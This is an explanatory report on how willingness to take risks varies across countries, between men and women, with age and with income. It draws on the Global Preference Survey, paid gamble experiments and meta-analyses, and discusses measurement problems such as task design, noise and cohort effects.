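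Haering and Heinrich also describe how an experiment's procedure can create a false difference between countries. The experimenters may behave differently, a translated word may have a different connotation, or the payment may be worth more in one country. As a check, researchers can run the experiment at two sites in each country. Vieider and colleagues did so in Beijing and Shanghai and found no difference after accounting for differences between the students. But this check can't detect a problem that both sites share, such as a poor translation.

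China is on the cautious side by world standards in both the GPS and the paid experiment, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Its position relative to the United States remains uncertain, and that depends at least as much on where the United States belongs as on where China does.

### The merged dataset, and which rankings hold

In *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, Becker and colleagues (2026) combined the GPS, the World Values Survey and other data into the Synthetic World Aggregate Preferences (SWAP) dataset, which covers 116 countries, 40 more than the GPS. They found broadly similar patterns around the world in the different datasets, but also systematic differences between methods of measurement.

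The GPS and the World Values Survey item have a correlation of 0.32, so the stable rankings that the blog reports for representative surveys can't hold equally for every pair of questions. The blog's finding also leaves out the student experiments, whose results differ most clearly from the GPS.

Merging scores can also mislead. If we average two standardised country scores that correlate at only 0.32, the average will correlate at about 0.81 with each of them. It will therefore look like a good summary of both, even if one measures a taste for adventure and the other a willingness to gamble. A merged score is useful for filling gaps in country coverage and reducing the influence of any single survey's quirks, but it is less useful for predicting how people in a given country would handle a specific financial risk.

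Comparing the GPS with the paid experiment by region gives a rough idea of which rankings depend on the method:

| Region or country | GPS | Paid gambles over gains | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | highest region | Nigeria and Ethiopia among the most risk tolerant | good |
| Western Europe | below average | Germany, Spain and Belgium cautious | good, except for the British sample |
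| Japan | relatively cautious | cautious | good |
| China | relatively cautious | slightly less cautious than the United States | partial |
| Latin America | about average | Nicaragua and Peru among the most risk tolerant, Brazil in the middle | partial |
| United States and Australia | above average, with Canada | among the most cautious | poor |

High risk tolerance in parts of Africa is the best-supported result. It appears in self-ratings, hypothetical choices and paid gambles, and also in Ethiopia, which the GPS did not cover. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk Taking Across the Life Span* describes a study of 77 countries in which Nigeria and Mali were again among the countries with higher risk taking. The paid gambles suggest, though, that this tolerance applies mainly when the chance of a gain is low or 50%.

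The position of the United States is much less certain. Americans may think of themselves as risk-takers without being unusually willing to gamble for money. In the paid experiment, the American students' general self-ratings were unrelated to their choices, which is consistent with this explanation. But those 97 students all came from one university in Michigan, while the GPS sampled 1,072 people from across the country. So we don't know whether the GPS score overstates Americans' willingness to take financial risks or the students were more cautious than Americans in general.

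## Do women take fewer risks than men in every country?

On average, women take fewer risks than men in nearly every country, but the difference is small, and its size depends heavily on the measure. Women scored 0.17 standard deviations (SD) lower than men on risk taking in the Global Preference Survey (GPS). Falk and colleagues found that women scored lower in 95% of the 76 countries, and 82% of those gaps were significant at the 10% level.

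The 0.17 figure, from Falk and Hermle's *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality* (2018), compares men and women in the same country with the same age, education, household income and self-rated maths skill. Without these adjustments, the average gap between men and women is 0.23 SD. The adjusted figure comes closer to isolating gender, but it may remove too much. If a lack of confidence makes some women both rate their maths skill lower and act more cautiously, adjusting for maths skill hides part of the gap.

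Risk taking had the largest gender gap of the six preferences in the GPS, but a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman only about 55% of the time. Differences between regions can be larger. For example, if the gender gap is 0.23 SD everywhere, the average woman in sub-Saharan Africa would score about +0.2 and the average man in Eastern Europe about 0.

The lack of a significant gap in some countries is weak evidence that men and women there are equally willing to take risks. With about 500 men and 500 women per country, the sampling error in one country's gap is at least 0.06 SD. Even if the true gap were 0.17 SD everywhere, about 15% of countries would show no significant gap at the 10% level, compared with the actual share of 22%. But a uniform gap would produce almost no countries where women score higher than men, and there are about four in the GPS, so the gap probably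 varies somewhat between countries.

### The gap depends on the task

Laboratory studies agree much less. By the economist Muriel Niederle's count, about 40% of them find no gender difference. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) examines in detail a very popular task that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002.

In this task, people make ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize starts at 10% and rises by ten points with each choice, so most people begin with the safer lottery and later switch to the riskier one. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times.

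By early 2013, more than 500 articles had cited Holt and Laury, but Filippin and Crosetto found only 20 that reported results by gender. So they asked the researchers who had published replications for their data, and received results from 54 studies with about 7,000 participants. Only five of the 54 had a significant gender gap.

Most of the 54 studies were far too small to detect a gap reliably, so their non-significant results are weak evidence against one. When Filippin and Crosetto pooled the data, women chose the safer lottery 5.78 times on average and men 5.46 times, a highly significant gap of 0.17 standard deviations. A single study would need about 1,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. The largest had about 800, and more than half had fewer than 100. A study of 100 people would find a significant gap only about one time in seven. The direction of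 the results is more informative, with women more cautious on average in 41 studies and men in 12.

The same problem affects Niederle's 40%. A study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that men and women are alike.

But sample size can't explain why other tasks produce much larger gaps. In the investment game, people receive money and decide how much to put into a lottery that returns 2.5 times the stake or nothing, at even odds. Charness and Gneezy (2012), in *Strong Evidence for Gender Differences in Risk Taking*, collected 15 sets of experiments with this game and found that women very consistently invested less. Most of these experiments were not about gender, so selective publication is a less likely explanation.

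The economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman designed a task in which people pick one of five options, ranging from a guaranteed 16 dollars to a coin flip for 48 dollars or nothing. In the bomb task, people earn money for each box they collect but lose everything if one of those boxes contains a bomb. *Gender differences in risk attitudes* (Filippin, 2016) lists the gaps for four of the tasks below, and the figure for the price list comes from Filippin and Crosetto.

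| Task | Offers a sure amount? | Odds | Gender gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb task | no | vary | 0 |
| Holt and Laury | no | vary | 0.17 |
| Price list: rising sure amounts against one coin flip | yes | 50/50 | about 0.35 in several studies, none in others |
| Eckel and Grossman | yes | 50/50 | 0.55 |
| Investment game | yes | 50/50 | 0.55 |

Filippin and Crosetto considered whether the Holt and Laury task is more confusing, so that noise hides a larger gender gap. The task does produce many inconsistent answers, but once they excluded the people who gave them, its results were no noisier than those of the other tasks. Two possible explanations remained, the sure amount and the fixed even odds, and the existing studies could not separate their effects. In a follow-up, *Safe Options Induce Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, Crosetto and Filippin (2017) point to the sure amount.

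This matters for the GPS because its staircase questions ask people to choose between a sure amount and a 50-50 lottery. The survey might have found a smaller gap with a different task. But the choice of lottery can't be the whole explanation, since more than half of the GPS score comes from a self-rating. Filippin and Crosetto also list self-ratings as a measure on which women score lower.

Random error has the opposite effect, making gaps between groups look smaller than they are. If 40% of the variance in GPS scores is noise, the unadjusted gap of 0.23 is really about 0.29.

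It isn't obvious which task best measures the gap between men and women. Tasks that offer a sure amount seem more relevant to financial advice, because an investor can usually leave the money in a bank account. The gap that matters to an adviser may therefore be larger than the one in the Holt and Laury task.

### General caution or a different response to the odds

Women may also differ from men in how they respond to probabilities rather than in how cautious they are overall. In l'Haridon and Vieider's paid experiment with students in 30 countries, the main gender difference was that women's willingness to take risks changed more with the probabilities involved, a pattern called likelihood dependence.

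An example with invented values shows what this means. Suppose men and women are equally pessimistic (β = 1 in l'Haridon and Vieider's formula), but men have a sensitivity to the odds of α = 0.8 and women of α = 0.7. Their certainty equivalents for a chance of 20 euros would be:

| Chance of winning | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 2 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 7 in 8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |

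The women in this example are more cautious than the men about the likely gain, slightly more cautious about the coin flip, and bolder about the long shot. A study that used only coin flips would not show this reversal.

Filippin and Crosetto's pooled data fit this account reasonably well. When they allowed for how people weight probabilities, the gender difference in relative risk aversion (γ) was no longer significant. Two of the three versions of the model showed a gender difference in probability weighting instead, although one of these differences was only weakly significant. But probability weighting can't explain why gaps are largest in tasks with fixed even odds. If women differ from men mainly in how they respond to probabilities, the gap should be at least as large in tasks where the probabilities vary.

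Careless answers can produce the same pattern as likelihood dependence, so carelessness is a possible explanation, but it doesn't have much support. Women gave inconsistent answers slightly more often than men in the pooled data (17% against 14%), but in Filippin and Crosetto's main models, the estimated noise in women's choices was, if anything, lower than in men's.

### Nelson's critique

In *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?*, the economist Julie Nelson (2015) objects to how researchers describe these results. She distinguishes a valid inference about the averages of two samples from a generalisation about women as a group. "Women are more risk averse than men" can mean either, and a reader may well take it to describe most women. Nelson recommends that economists report the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance.

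One of Nelson's measures, the index of similarity, is roughly the share of women who could be paired with a man who made the same choice. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves with equal spread, about 93% of women have a match when the gap is 0.17 SD, and about 78% still do when it is 0.55 SD.

Nelson also argues that economists expect a gap and therefore overstate it. In *The power of stereotyping and confirmation bias to overwhelm* (2014), Nelson examined a sample of published articles and concluded that the evidence for this supposedly robust finding is much weaker than claimed. Nelson (2013) reanalysed the experiments that Charness and Gneezy had collected and also found a weaker case than they had presented.

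The critique is right about the wording, but there is still an average gap. The GPS found one in a sample of 80,000 people, where chance is not a plausible explanation. The Holt and Laury replications also make it possible to check for selective reporting, since most of the researchers had never published their results by gender. Filippin and Crosetto found no sign that researchers had held back results without a gap. They suggest that many weren't interested in gender, because they had used the task only as a control in experiments on other topics.

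### Does the gap grow as countries become richer and more equal?

Falk and Hermle tested two opposing predictions about where gender differences in preferences should be largest. According to the social role hypothesis, societies teach men and women different roles, which shape their preferences. Economic development and equality weaken these roles, so the differences should shrink. According to the resource hypothesis, people can develop and express their own preferences only once they have enough money and independence, so the differences should grow as countries become richer and women gain equal access to resources. This hypothesis doesn't require the differences to be innate, and Falk and Hermle take no position on where they come from.

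They first estimated the gender gap in each preference in each country. Then they combined the six gaps into one index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation. They used the same method to combine four measures of gender equality: an index from the World Economic Forum, one from the United Nations, the ratio of women to men in the labour force, and the number of years since women gained the vote.

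The combined gender gap was larger in richer countries (r = 0.67) and in more gender-equal ones (r = 0.56), as the resource hypothesis predicts. The correlations were weaker for risk taking alone, at 0.37 for income and 0.34 for equality. National income accounts for about 45% of the variation in the combined gap but only about 14% in the risk gap. When Falk and Hermle controlled for equality, the correlation between income and the risk gap fell to 0.29. When they controlled for income, the correlation with equality fell to 0.20, which was significant only at the 10% level.

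Part of the link could come from the choice of units. Falk and Hermle divided each gap by the spread of scores within its own country, so the gap looks larger in a country where people answer more alike. When they used the worldwide spread instead, the correlation between the risk gap and income fell from 0.37 to 0.30, so the choice of units explains only a small part of the link.

Cerioli and Formozov (2024), in *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences*, repeated the analysis with the same survey data. They left out respondents' education and income, which they could not access, but got almost the same results, 0.68 for national income and 0.61 for equality. Using a regression method that gives less weight to outliers changed the results little.

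Their main objection was to the equality index. It counts the ratio of women to men in the labour force three times, once by itself and once inside each of the two international indexes. The date of women's suffrage is also a rough guide to equality. They give the example of West Germany, where married women needed their husband's permission to work until 1977, although German women had gained the vote in 1918.

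Cerioli and Formozov therefore replaced the custom index with three established ones, used separately. With the six preferences combined, the link to economic development held. The link to equality was significant with only one index, and weak (r = 0.28). The Cerioli and Formozov supplement gives the results for risk taking alone:

| Equality index | Risk gap and income, controlling for equality | Risk gap and equality, controlling for income |
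|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, Global Gender Gap Index | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| United Nations, Gender Development Index | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| United Nations, Gender Inequality Index | 0.03 | 0.22 |

With the first two indexes, the gap in risk taking is related to income, not equality. The third index gives the opposite result, but it correlates at 0.85 with national income, partly because it includes measures of reproductive health that tend to be worse in poor countries. It can therefore hardly separate the effect of equality from that of income, so the first two rows are better evidence.

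The implied effect is also modest. The risk gap is 0.04 to 0.05 SD wider when log national income is one SD higher. The average gap is 0.17 SD, so it would be roughly 0.12 SD in a fairly poor country and 0.22 SD in a fairly rich one.

### Western culture and other explanations

Rich and gender-equal countries also tend to be Western, which makes it hard to tell what drives the correlations. Berggren and Bergh (2025) take up this problem in *Simpson's gender-equality paradox*. The title refers to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole dataset disappears or reverses within its groups. For example, gender differences may be larger in Sweden than in Pakistan even if they don't grow with equality among Protestant countries or among Asian ones.

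The reanalysis sorted countries into seven cultural groups, such as Latin America and Orthodox Europe, and controlled for these groups in data from earlier studies (Asterisk, *The gender equality paradox that wasn't*). Berggren concludes that there is no strong evidence that equality makes gender differences more visible (Uppsala University, *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox*, 2025).

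This strengthens the doubts about equality more than the doubts about income. Falk and Hermle had already controlled for continent, climate and other geography, and the link between income and the combined gap barely weakened. Continents are crude categories, though, since they put Sweden and Romania together. Controlling for culture also makes a real relationship harder to detect, because countries within a cultural group differ less in wealth and equality.

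A wider gap in richer countries is also hard to interpret, because women there might be more cautious than women elsewhere, men might be bolder, or both might be more cautious but women more so. *Deconstructing the gender equality paradox*, a 2024 reanalysis, argues that researchers can't interpret the gaps without looking at men's and women's averages separately. The reanalysis covered risk taking and other economic preferences in 75 countries, according to PsyPost's *New study challenges the gender equality paradox*. The patterns differed widely across the 15 traits it examined, so a result for six combined preferences may not hold for risk taking alone.

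Gender roles also may not weaken as countries get richer. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Economic development strengthens gender stereotypes on career and family, study finds*, reports on research in which people in richer countries associated men with careers and women with family more strongly than people in poorer countries did. Cerioli and Formozov speculate that companies in rich markets use stereotypes to sell a wider range of products, which reinforces the stereotypes. If roles don't weaken, they could still shape preferences, as the social role hypothesis assumes, even though the gap between men and women grows with income.

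Comparing countries at a single point in time can't settle this. Berggren recommends following countries over many years or using natural experiments, such as a reform that affects only some people. The GPS interviews took place only in 2012, so they can't show whether the gap in any country widened as it grew richer.

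## Do people take fewer risks as they grow older?

In surveys, older people are less willing to take risks than younger people in almost every country, but the difference nearly disappears in experiments with gambles. The survey difference alone doesn't show that people become more cautious as they age, because today's 70-year-olds may have been cautious all their lives.

For the Global Preference Survey (GPS), Falk and colleagues compared people of different ages in the same country, holding gender and self-rated maths skill constant. In their estimates, the part of the risk-taking score that depends on age is

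−0.083 × (age/100) − 1.20 × (age/100)².

This equals −0.065 at age 20 and −0.646 at age 70, so a 70-year-old scores about 0.58 standard deviations (SD) below a 20-year-old.

| Age | Score compared with a 20-year-old (SD) |
|---|---|
| 30 | −0.07 |
| 40 | −0.16 |
| 50 | −0.28 |
| 60 | −0.42 |
| 70 | −0.58 |
| 80 | −0.77 |

The average gap in willingness to take risks between 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds is therefore more than three times the gap between men and women (0.17 SD), and it exceeds the largest gap between world regions (0.46 SD). Even so, a random 70-year-old would be more willing to take risks than a random 20-year-old about one time in three.

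The decline appears both in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and in the rest of the sample. Patience, by contrast, peaks in middle age in OECD countries but falls steadily with age elsewhere, so the survey can detect differences in age patterns between the two groups.

### Ageing, generations and events

A single survey can't separate the effect of age from the effect of year of birth, because people of the same age were born at about the same time. In a 2012 survey, every 70-year-old was born around 1942 and every 20-year-old around 1992. The older group may be more cautious because people become more cautious with age, or because growing up in the 1940s and 1950s made that generation cautious for life.

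The second possibility is realistic. The economist Stefanie Schurer cites evidence that risk preferences differ between birth cohorts because they have lived through different economic conditions. The similarity between OECD and other countries is some evidence against this explanation, since a 70-year-old in Ghana and one in Canada have had very different lives. But in most countries the young have grown up richer and better educated than their grandparents, which could produce similar generation gaps.

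Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, help because a person's birth year never changes. They introduce a new problem, though, since the calendar year advances along with the person's age. Suppose that

score = a × age + b × birth year + c × calendar year.

Suppose risk-taking changes by a with each year of age, by b with each later year of birth, and by c with each calendar year. In a single survey, people who are a year older were also born a year earlier, so they differ from people a year younger by a − b. When a panel follows one person for a year, age and calendar year both rise by one, so that person's risk-taking changes by a + c. These two equations can't determine all three unknowns, and more interviews don't add a third equation.

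GPS scores are about 0.12 SD lower, on average, for each extra decade of age. If ageing explains the whole difference, the scores of people in a panel will fall by that much over ten years, whereas they will not change if the difference is entirely between generations. Researchers can easily tell these two cases apart with a panel. But if generations differ and a long recession also makes everyone 0.12 SD more cautious over those ten years, the panel's scores will fall exactly as much as they would from ageing alone.

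Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Risk attitudes across the life course*, used large panels from Germany and the Netherlands to get around this. They controlled for specific factors that could change risk attitudes from one period to another, such as economic growth, instead of giving each calendar year its own effect. Growth rises and falls while age only goes up, so a model can separate their effects. This works only if the chosen factors capture everything relevant about each period. If people slowly become more cautious for a reason that is neither ageing nor one of these factors, the change will look like an effect of ageing.

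With this method, willingness to take risks fell at a steady rate until about age 65 and more slowly after that. This is good evidence that ageing itself matters, at least in two rich European countries. Individuals don't all follow the average. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age* reports that people in the German panel changed most at those two stages of life.

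In the GPS curve, the decline instead speeds up, from 0.07 SD in people's twenties to 0.16 SD in their sixties. This may partly result from the formula, which has only an age term and an age-squared term. Its curve bends the same way at every age, so it can't follow a straight line until 65 and then level off. Most adults are under 65, so they largely determine the curve, and the figures for ages 70 and 80 may be somewhat too low.

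### Where the decline is flatter

Mata, Josef and Hertwig (2016), in *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe*, used the World Values Survey question about adventure and risk to study how the propensity to take risks varies with age among 147,118 people in 77 countries. Scores fell with age in the vast majority of countries.

Changes in people's circumstances, such as marrying and having children, may explain part of the decline, but not most of it. Parents scored 0.13 SD lower than otherwise similar people without children, and married people scored 0.09 SD lower than unmarried people. The effect of age shrank by 28% when the researchers controlled for parenthood, marriage, work and education.

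The decline was steeper in some countries than in others, and Nigeria and Mali did not fit the usual pattern. To explain the variation, the researchers built an index of hardship from each country's homicide rate, national income, income inequality, infant mortality, life expectancy and gender equality in primary schooling. The decline tended to be flatter in countries with more hardship (r = 0.56), and hardship can account for about 31% of the variation in slopes between countries.

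The researchers explain this using life-history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology about how organisms divide time and energy between survival and reproduction. Where many people die young and resources are scarce, caution may not be worthwhile, because a careful person may die early anyway. Taking risks to compete for partners and resources can then be the better strategy, and remain so for more of adult life. In a safe and rich country, people gain more from protecting what they have.

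Other theories also fit the data. An older person without a pension may have to keep taking risks to earn a living, which has nothing to do with reproduction. Differences between generations could also produce the pattern. A 70-year-old South Korean grew up in a poor country and a 20-year-old in a rich one, whereas in Mali both grew up poor. If childhood conditions shape risk preferences, the gap between old and young would be larger in South Korea even if nobody's preferences changed with age. The World Values Survey can't rule this out because it interviews different people each time.

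### Self-ratings fall with age, but task results barely do

Two meta-analyses from the University of Basel, both in Bagaïni's dissertation *Measuring Risk Preference* (2023), show very different results for self-ratings and behavioural tasks.

*Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (Liu, Bagaïni and colleagues, 2023) combined self-ratings from 187,733 people in 26 samples across 19 countries, each with at least three rounds of interviews. Willingness to take risks fell with age in every area of life analysed, by 0.08 to 0.18 standard deviations per decade. The decline was steepest for risks at work (0.18) and in leisure activities (0.17), and shallower for driving, health and money. Declining physical ability could explain the steep fall for leisure, since physical ability matters more for skiing than for choosing a savings account.

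These figures are close to the GPS average of 0.12 SD per decade. However, they are weaker evidence about ageing than the use of panels suggests, because the main model combines changes within each person with differences between people of different ages. Liu and colleagues also compared people who were over 60 at their first interview with younger ones, and found differences between these cohorts for risks involving money, work and health. This is a rough check, because age at first interview doesn't separate generation from age very well.

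The countries are also unrepresentative. Most are in Europe, and the others are the United States, Australia, Japan, Israel and Kyrgyzstan. None is in Africa or Latin America, so we can't use the panels to check whether the flatter decline in places like Nigeria is real.

Bagaïni and colleagues combined 193 results from 57 articles on behavioural tasks, all based on choices about money. The correlation between age and risk taking was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.02), so there was no clear age difference overall. For gambles with only gains, risk taking declined slightly with age, with a correlation of −0.06. In a study with equal numbers of young and old people, a correlation of that size corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 SD, a fifth of the GPS gap between ages 20 and 70.

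An earlier meta-analysis suggested that age differences appear mainly when participants must learn the odds by trial and error. With more studies available, the Basel researchers no longer found a significant difference in age effects between these tasks and tasks with stated odds.

Noise in the task scores can't explain why the gap is so small. Even if half the variance in these scores were random error, correcting for it would raise the gap only from 0.12 SD to about 0.17 SD.

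Self-ratings and small gambles probably measure different things. When people rate their general willingness to take risks, they may think of ladders, motorbikes and changing jobs, all of which become more dangerous or less useful with age. A gamble for 20 euros is the same at 25 and at 75. But self-rated willingness to take financial risks also falls with age, so physical danger can't be the whole explanation. Financial self-ratings may fall partly because older investors have less time to recover from a loss, which doesn't matter in a small gamble. Such gambles may therefore be a poor guide to how a retired person wants to invest.

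### Cognitive ability and decision errors

Cognitive ability complicates all these comparisons, because it varies with age and affects how people handle the tasks. In the GPS, each extra point on the 0 to 10 self-rating of maths skill is associated with a 0.046 SD higher risk-taking score. Someone who answers 8 scores, on average, about 0.28 SD above someone who answers 2.

People who are good with numbers may really be more willing to take risks, for instance because they trust their own judgement of the odds. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis by Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), tests the alternative explanation that people with lower cognitive ability have the same preferences but make more mistakes, which look like a risk preference in many tasks.

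For example, suppose people choose six times between a sure amount and a coin flip for 100 dollars or nothing. One version of the task offers mostly low sure amounts and the other mostly high ones. A risk-neutral person takes the flip whenever the sure amount is below 50 dollars. Someone who picks at random takes the flip three times on average in either version.

| Sure amounts offered | Flips taken if risk neutral | Flips taken at random | Apparent certainty equivalent of random choice |
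|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 | 5 | 3 | 30 (risk averse) |
| 45, 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 1 | 3 | 70 (risk seeking) |

The last column gives the value at which a consistent person would switch after three flips. Even occasional mistakes change how much a person appears to value the flip. A risk-neutral person who picks at random in a third of the choices appears to value it at about 43 dollars in the low version and 57 in the high one.

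Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Andersson and colleagues in which participants completed two lists of choices, one that made random choice look risk averse and another that made it look risk seeking. People with lower cognitive ability chose at random more often, and they appeared more risk averse on the first list but more risk seeking on the second. A real difference in preferences can't easily explain this reversal.

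Across the 30 studies in the meta-analysis, the correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion was only −0.03, with a 95% credible interval from −0.08 to 0.02. It varied with the design of the task:

| How random choice looks in the task | Number of results | Average correlation between ability and risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 36 | −0.10 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0.02 |
| Risk seeking | 14 | 0.01 |

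*(The researchers could not classify the other two results.)*

The first row fits the error explanation, because people who make more mistakes look more cautious in such tasks. The last row fits less well, because lower ability should look like risk seeking there and produce a clearly positive correlation, but the average is almost zero. Errors therefore explain why many studies found that cleverer people take more risks, but the evidence for the opposite effect comes mainly from experiments such as Andersson's.

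Errors also can't explain the link with maths skill in the GPS, because random answers to its hypothetical choices tend to raise a person's risk-taking score. A habit of choosing high or low numbers is a more plausible source of bias. Respondents rated both their maths skill and their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, so someone who tends to pick high numbers will score high on both. The remaining link may be a real difference in preferences, but the GPS can't show how large it is.

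By the same reasoning, if older people make more mistakes, they will look more cautious in tasks where random choice looks risk averse, the most common design in the 2022 meta-analysis. Mistakes could therefore explain part of the small decline in risk taking that the Basel researchers found for gains. In the GPS's hypothetical choices, mistakes would instead make older people look bolder, so mistakes can't have produced the decline there and may have hidden some of it.

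## Why do richer people take more risks while richer countries take fewer?

Nobody has fully explained this pattern, which some researchers call the risk-income paradox. Wealth can lead people to accept more risks without changing their preferences, which helps explain why richer people take more risks than poorer people in the same country. But by the same reasoning, people in rich countries should take more risks than people in poor ones, and on average they take fewer.

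Bouchouicha and Vieider (2019), in *Growth, entrepreneurship, and risk-tolerance*, found both patterns in one dataset. Between 2005 and 2014, about 107,000 people in 78 countries answered the World Values Survey question about adventure and risk, and placed their household in one of ten income groups for their own country. People one standard deviation (SD) higher on the income scale scored 0.07 SD higher on risk tolerance, but average risk tolerance was lower in countries with higher national income per person (r = −0.34).

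Their model with both kinds of income predicts these scores:

| Household income compared with the national average | Country with 5,000 dollars per person | Country with 50,000 dollars per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD above | +0.17 | −0.08 |
| average | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| 1 SD below | +0.04 | −0.22 |

Risk-taking scores rise with income within each country, but both households in the poor country score higher than either household in the rich one. All these differences are small compared with the variation between individuals.

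Both patterns appear in other datasets, but to varying degrees. *The Cultural Geography of Choice* reports that Becker and colleagues also found richer individuals more willing to take risks, while average willingness is "frequently" lower in more developed countries. The country pattern is clear in l'Haridon and Vieider's paid gambles, but they report that it is much weaker in the Global Preference Survey (GPS), where the United States, Canada and Australia score above average. For individuals, Bouchouicha and Vieider list several studies that found mixed results or no link between income and risk tolerance.

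### The same preference at different levels of wealth

Suppose two people both have log utility (γ = 1), and each can take a gamble with an even chance of winning 600 or losing 400, which pays 100 on average. The first has wealth of 1,000, so they would end up with either 1,600 or 600. The certainty equivalent is √(1,600 × 600), or about 980, which is 20 less than they have now, so they refuse. The second has wealth of 100,000. The gamble is worth about 99 to them, so they accept.

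| Wealth | Value of the gamble | Given up because of the risk | Absolute risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −20 | 120 | 0.001 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 100 | 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | +88 | 12 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | +99 | 1 | 0.00001 |

The last column shows absolute risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person dislikes a risk of a fixed size in money. Economists define it as −u″(w)/u′(w), where w is wealth, u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Multiplying it by w gives relative risk aversion, γ. With log utility, absolute risk aversion is 1/w, so it falls as people get richer, while γ is 1 at every level of wealth.

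When a gamble is small compared with a person's wealth, the amount they would give up to avoid the risk is about half their absolute risk aversion times the variance of the payoff. The variance here is 250,000, so a person with wealth of 100,000 would give up about 1.25.

The difference disappears if the gamble grows in proportion to wealth. The person with 100,000 would refuse an even chance of winning 60,000 or losing 40,000, just as the person with 1,000 refuses the original bet. An observer who saw only their choices on the original bet would conclude that the richer person likes risk more, although the two have identical preferences.

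People's circumstances may therefore explain part of the pattern within countries. Risk tolerance can also raise income, since people who tolerate risk may choose riskier jobs that pay more on average. Bouchouicha and Vieider note that labour economists usually emphasise this effect, while development economists emphasise the effect of income on risk tolerance.

### Stakes and background risk

If everyone in the world had the same γ, a gamble of fixed size would be least attractive in the poorest countries. L'Haridon and Vieider's experiment comes close to testing this, because they made the stakes equal in purchasing power rather than proportional to income. The most common prize, 20 euros, was worth about a week's average income in Ethiopia and less than a day's in Germany. Ethiopian students were still much less pessimistic about gains than German students, so unequal stakes can't explain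 the result. Raising or lowering the stakes by 20% made no difference in pilot studies, but this is a poor guide to the effect of a 35-fold difference in average income.

The GPS scaled the amounts to each country's median household income, which largely removes the problem between countries but not within them. A rich and a poor Kenyan considered the same amounts, which were a smaller share of the rich person's income. This could have contributed to the link between personal income and risk-taking in the GPS. However, the World Values Survey question doesn't mention money, and the answers to it show the same link.

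Background risk is a risk that a person already faces and can't insure against, such as a failed harvest or a lost job. A farmer with log utility who has 1,600 for certain would accept a gamble with even odds of winning 600 or losing 400, because it is worth about 25 to them. If the harvest will instead leave the farmer with either 2,400 or 800, at even odds, the average is still 1,600, but the farmer refuses the gamble, because losing it after a bad harvest would leave only 400.

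Poorer households often have less insurance and smaller savings, so background risk can help explain why they are more cautious than their richer neighbours. But people in poor countries generally have more background risk than people in rich ones. Background risk, like wealth, should therefore make poor countries more cautious, which makes it harder to explain why they take more risks.

According to other theories, a dangerous environment makes people bolder. In the life-history account of ageing, for example, caution is less worthwhile where many people die young. Bouchouicha and Vieider object that such theories should apply to neighbourhoods as well as countries. Poor people usually live in riskier conditions than rich people in the same country, so they should be bolder, but they aren't.

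### Samples and survey scales

Unusual student samples probably don't explain the paradox. The World Values Survey, which samples the adult population, is evidence against that explanation, and so is L'Haridon and Vieider's comparison with Ethiopian villagers. They also cite the study of these villagers as one in which people with higher incomes took more risks. Both halves of the paradox therefore appear in rural Ethiopia, because the villagers as a group took more risks than Western students.

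Poor countries also have younger populations, and young people are more willing to take risks. When Bouchouicha and Vieider controlled for age, sex, education and marital status, the link between national income and risk tolerance shrank by only about a fifth.

How people answer survey questions could matter more. Optimistic respondents may overstate both their income rank and how adventurous they are, which would create a false link between the two within countries. To check this, Bouchouicha and Vieider controlled for life satisfaction, and the link with income barely changed. Life satisfaction is only a rough measure of optimism, but if optimism explained most of the link, the control should have weakened it more.

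People tend to rate themselves against their neighbours, which makes countries look more alike but can't by itself make poor countries look bolder. A cultural habit of praising adventure could make them look bolder, but it would hardly affect choices between a lottery and a sum of money. Across the 23 countries in both datasets, average answers to the adventure question correlated at 0.40 with risk taking in the paid gambles. With so few countries, that is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. It is modest evidence that the survey measures more than how people talk about adventure.

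### Selection and growth

Two economic theories can explain why richer people take more risks while richer countries take fewer. Oded Galor and Stelios Michalopoulos proposed in 2012 that natural selection favoured risk-tolerant people in poor agrarian societies. In the version that Bouchouicha and Vieider tested, such people earned more and raised more children. As a country grows rich, children become expensive relative to other goods, and risk-tolerant people are the first to have fewer. Children tend to resemble their parents in risk tolerance, so cautious people gradually become a larger share of the population.

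Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti suggested in 2014 that parents deliberately prepare their children for the economy they will live in. Parents encourage risk-taking if entrepreneurs earn much more than employees, and perhaps also if life in their country is generally risky.

Bouchouicha and Vieider found little support for the second theory. Countries where the self-employed earned more relative to employees had slightly lower average risk tolerance (r = −0.22), the opposite of the prediction. Countries that had grown faster between 1990 and 2010 were more risk tolerant (r = 0.29), as the theory predicts, but this link disappeared after they controlled for political and legal institutions. The test isn't decisive, because self-employment can mean owning a factory in one country and selling fruit by the road in another.

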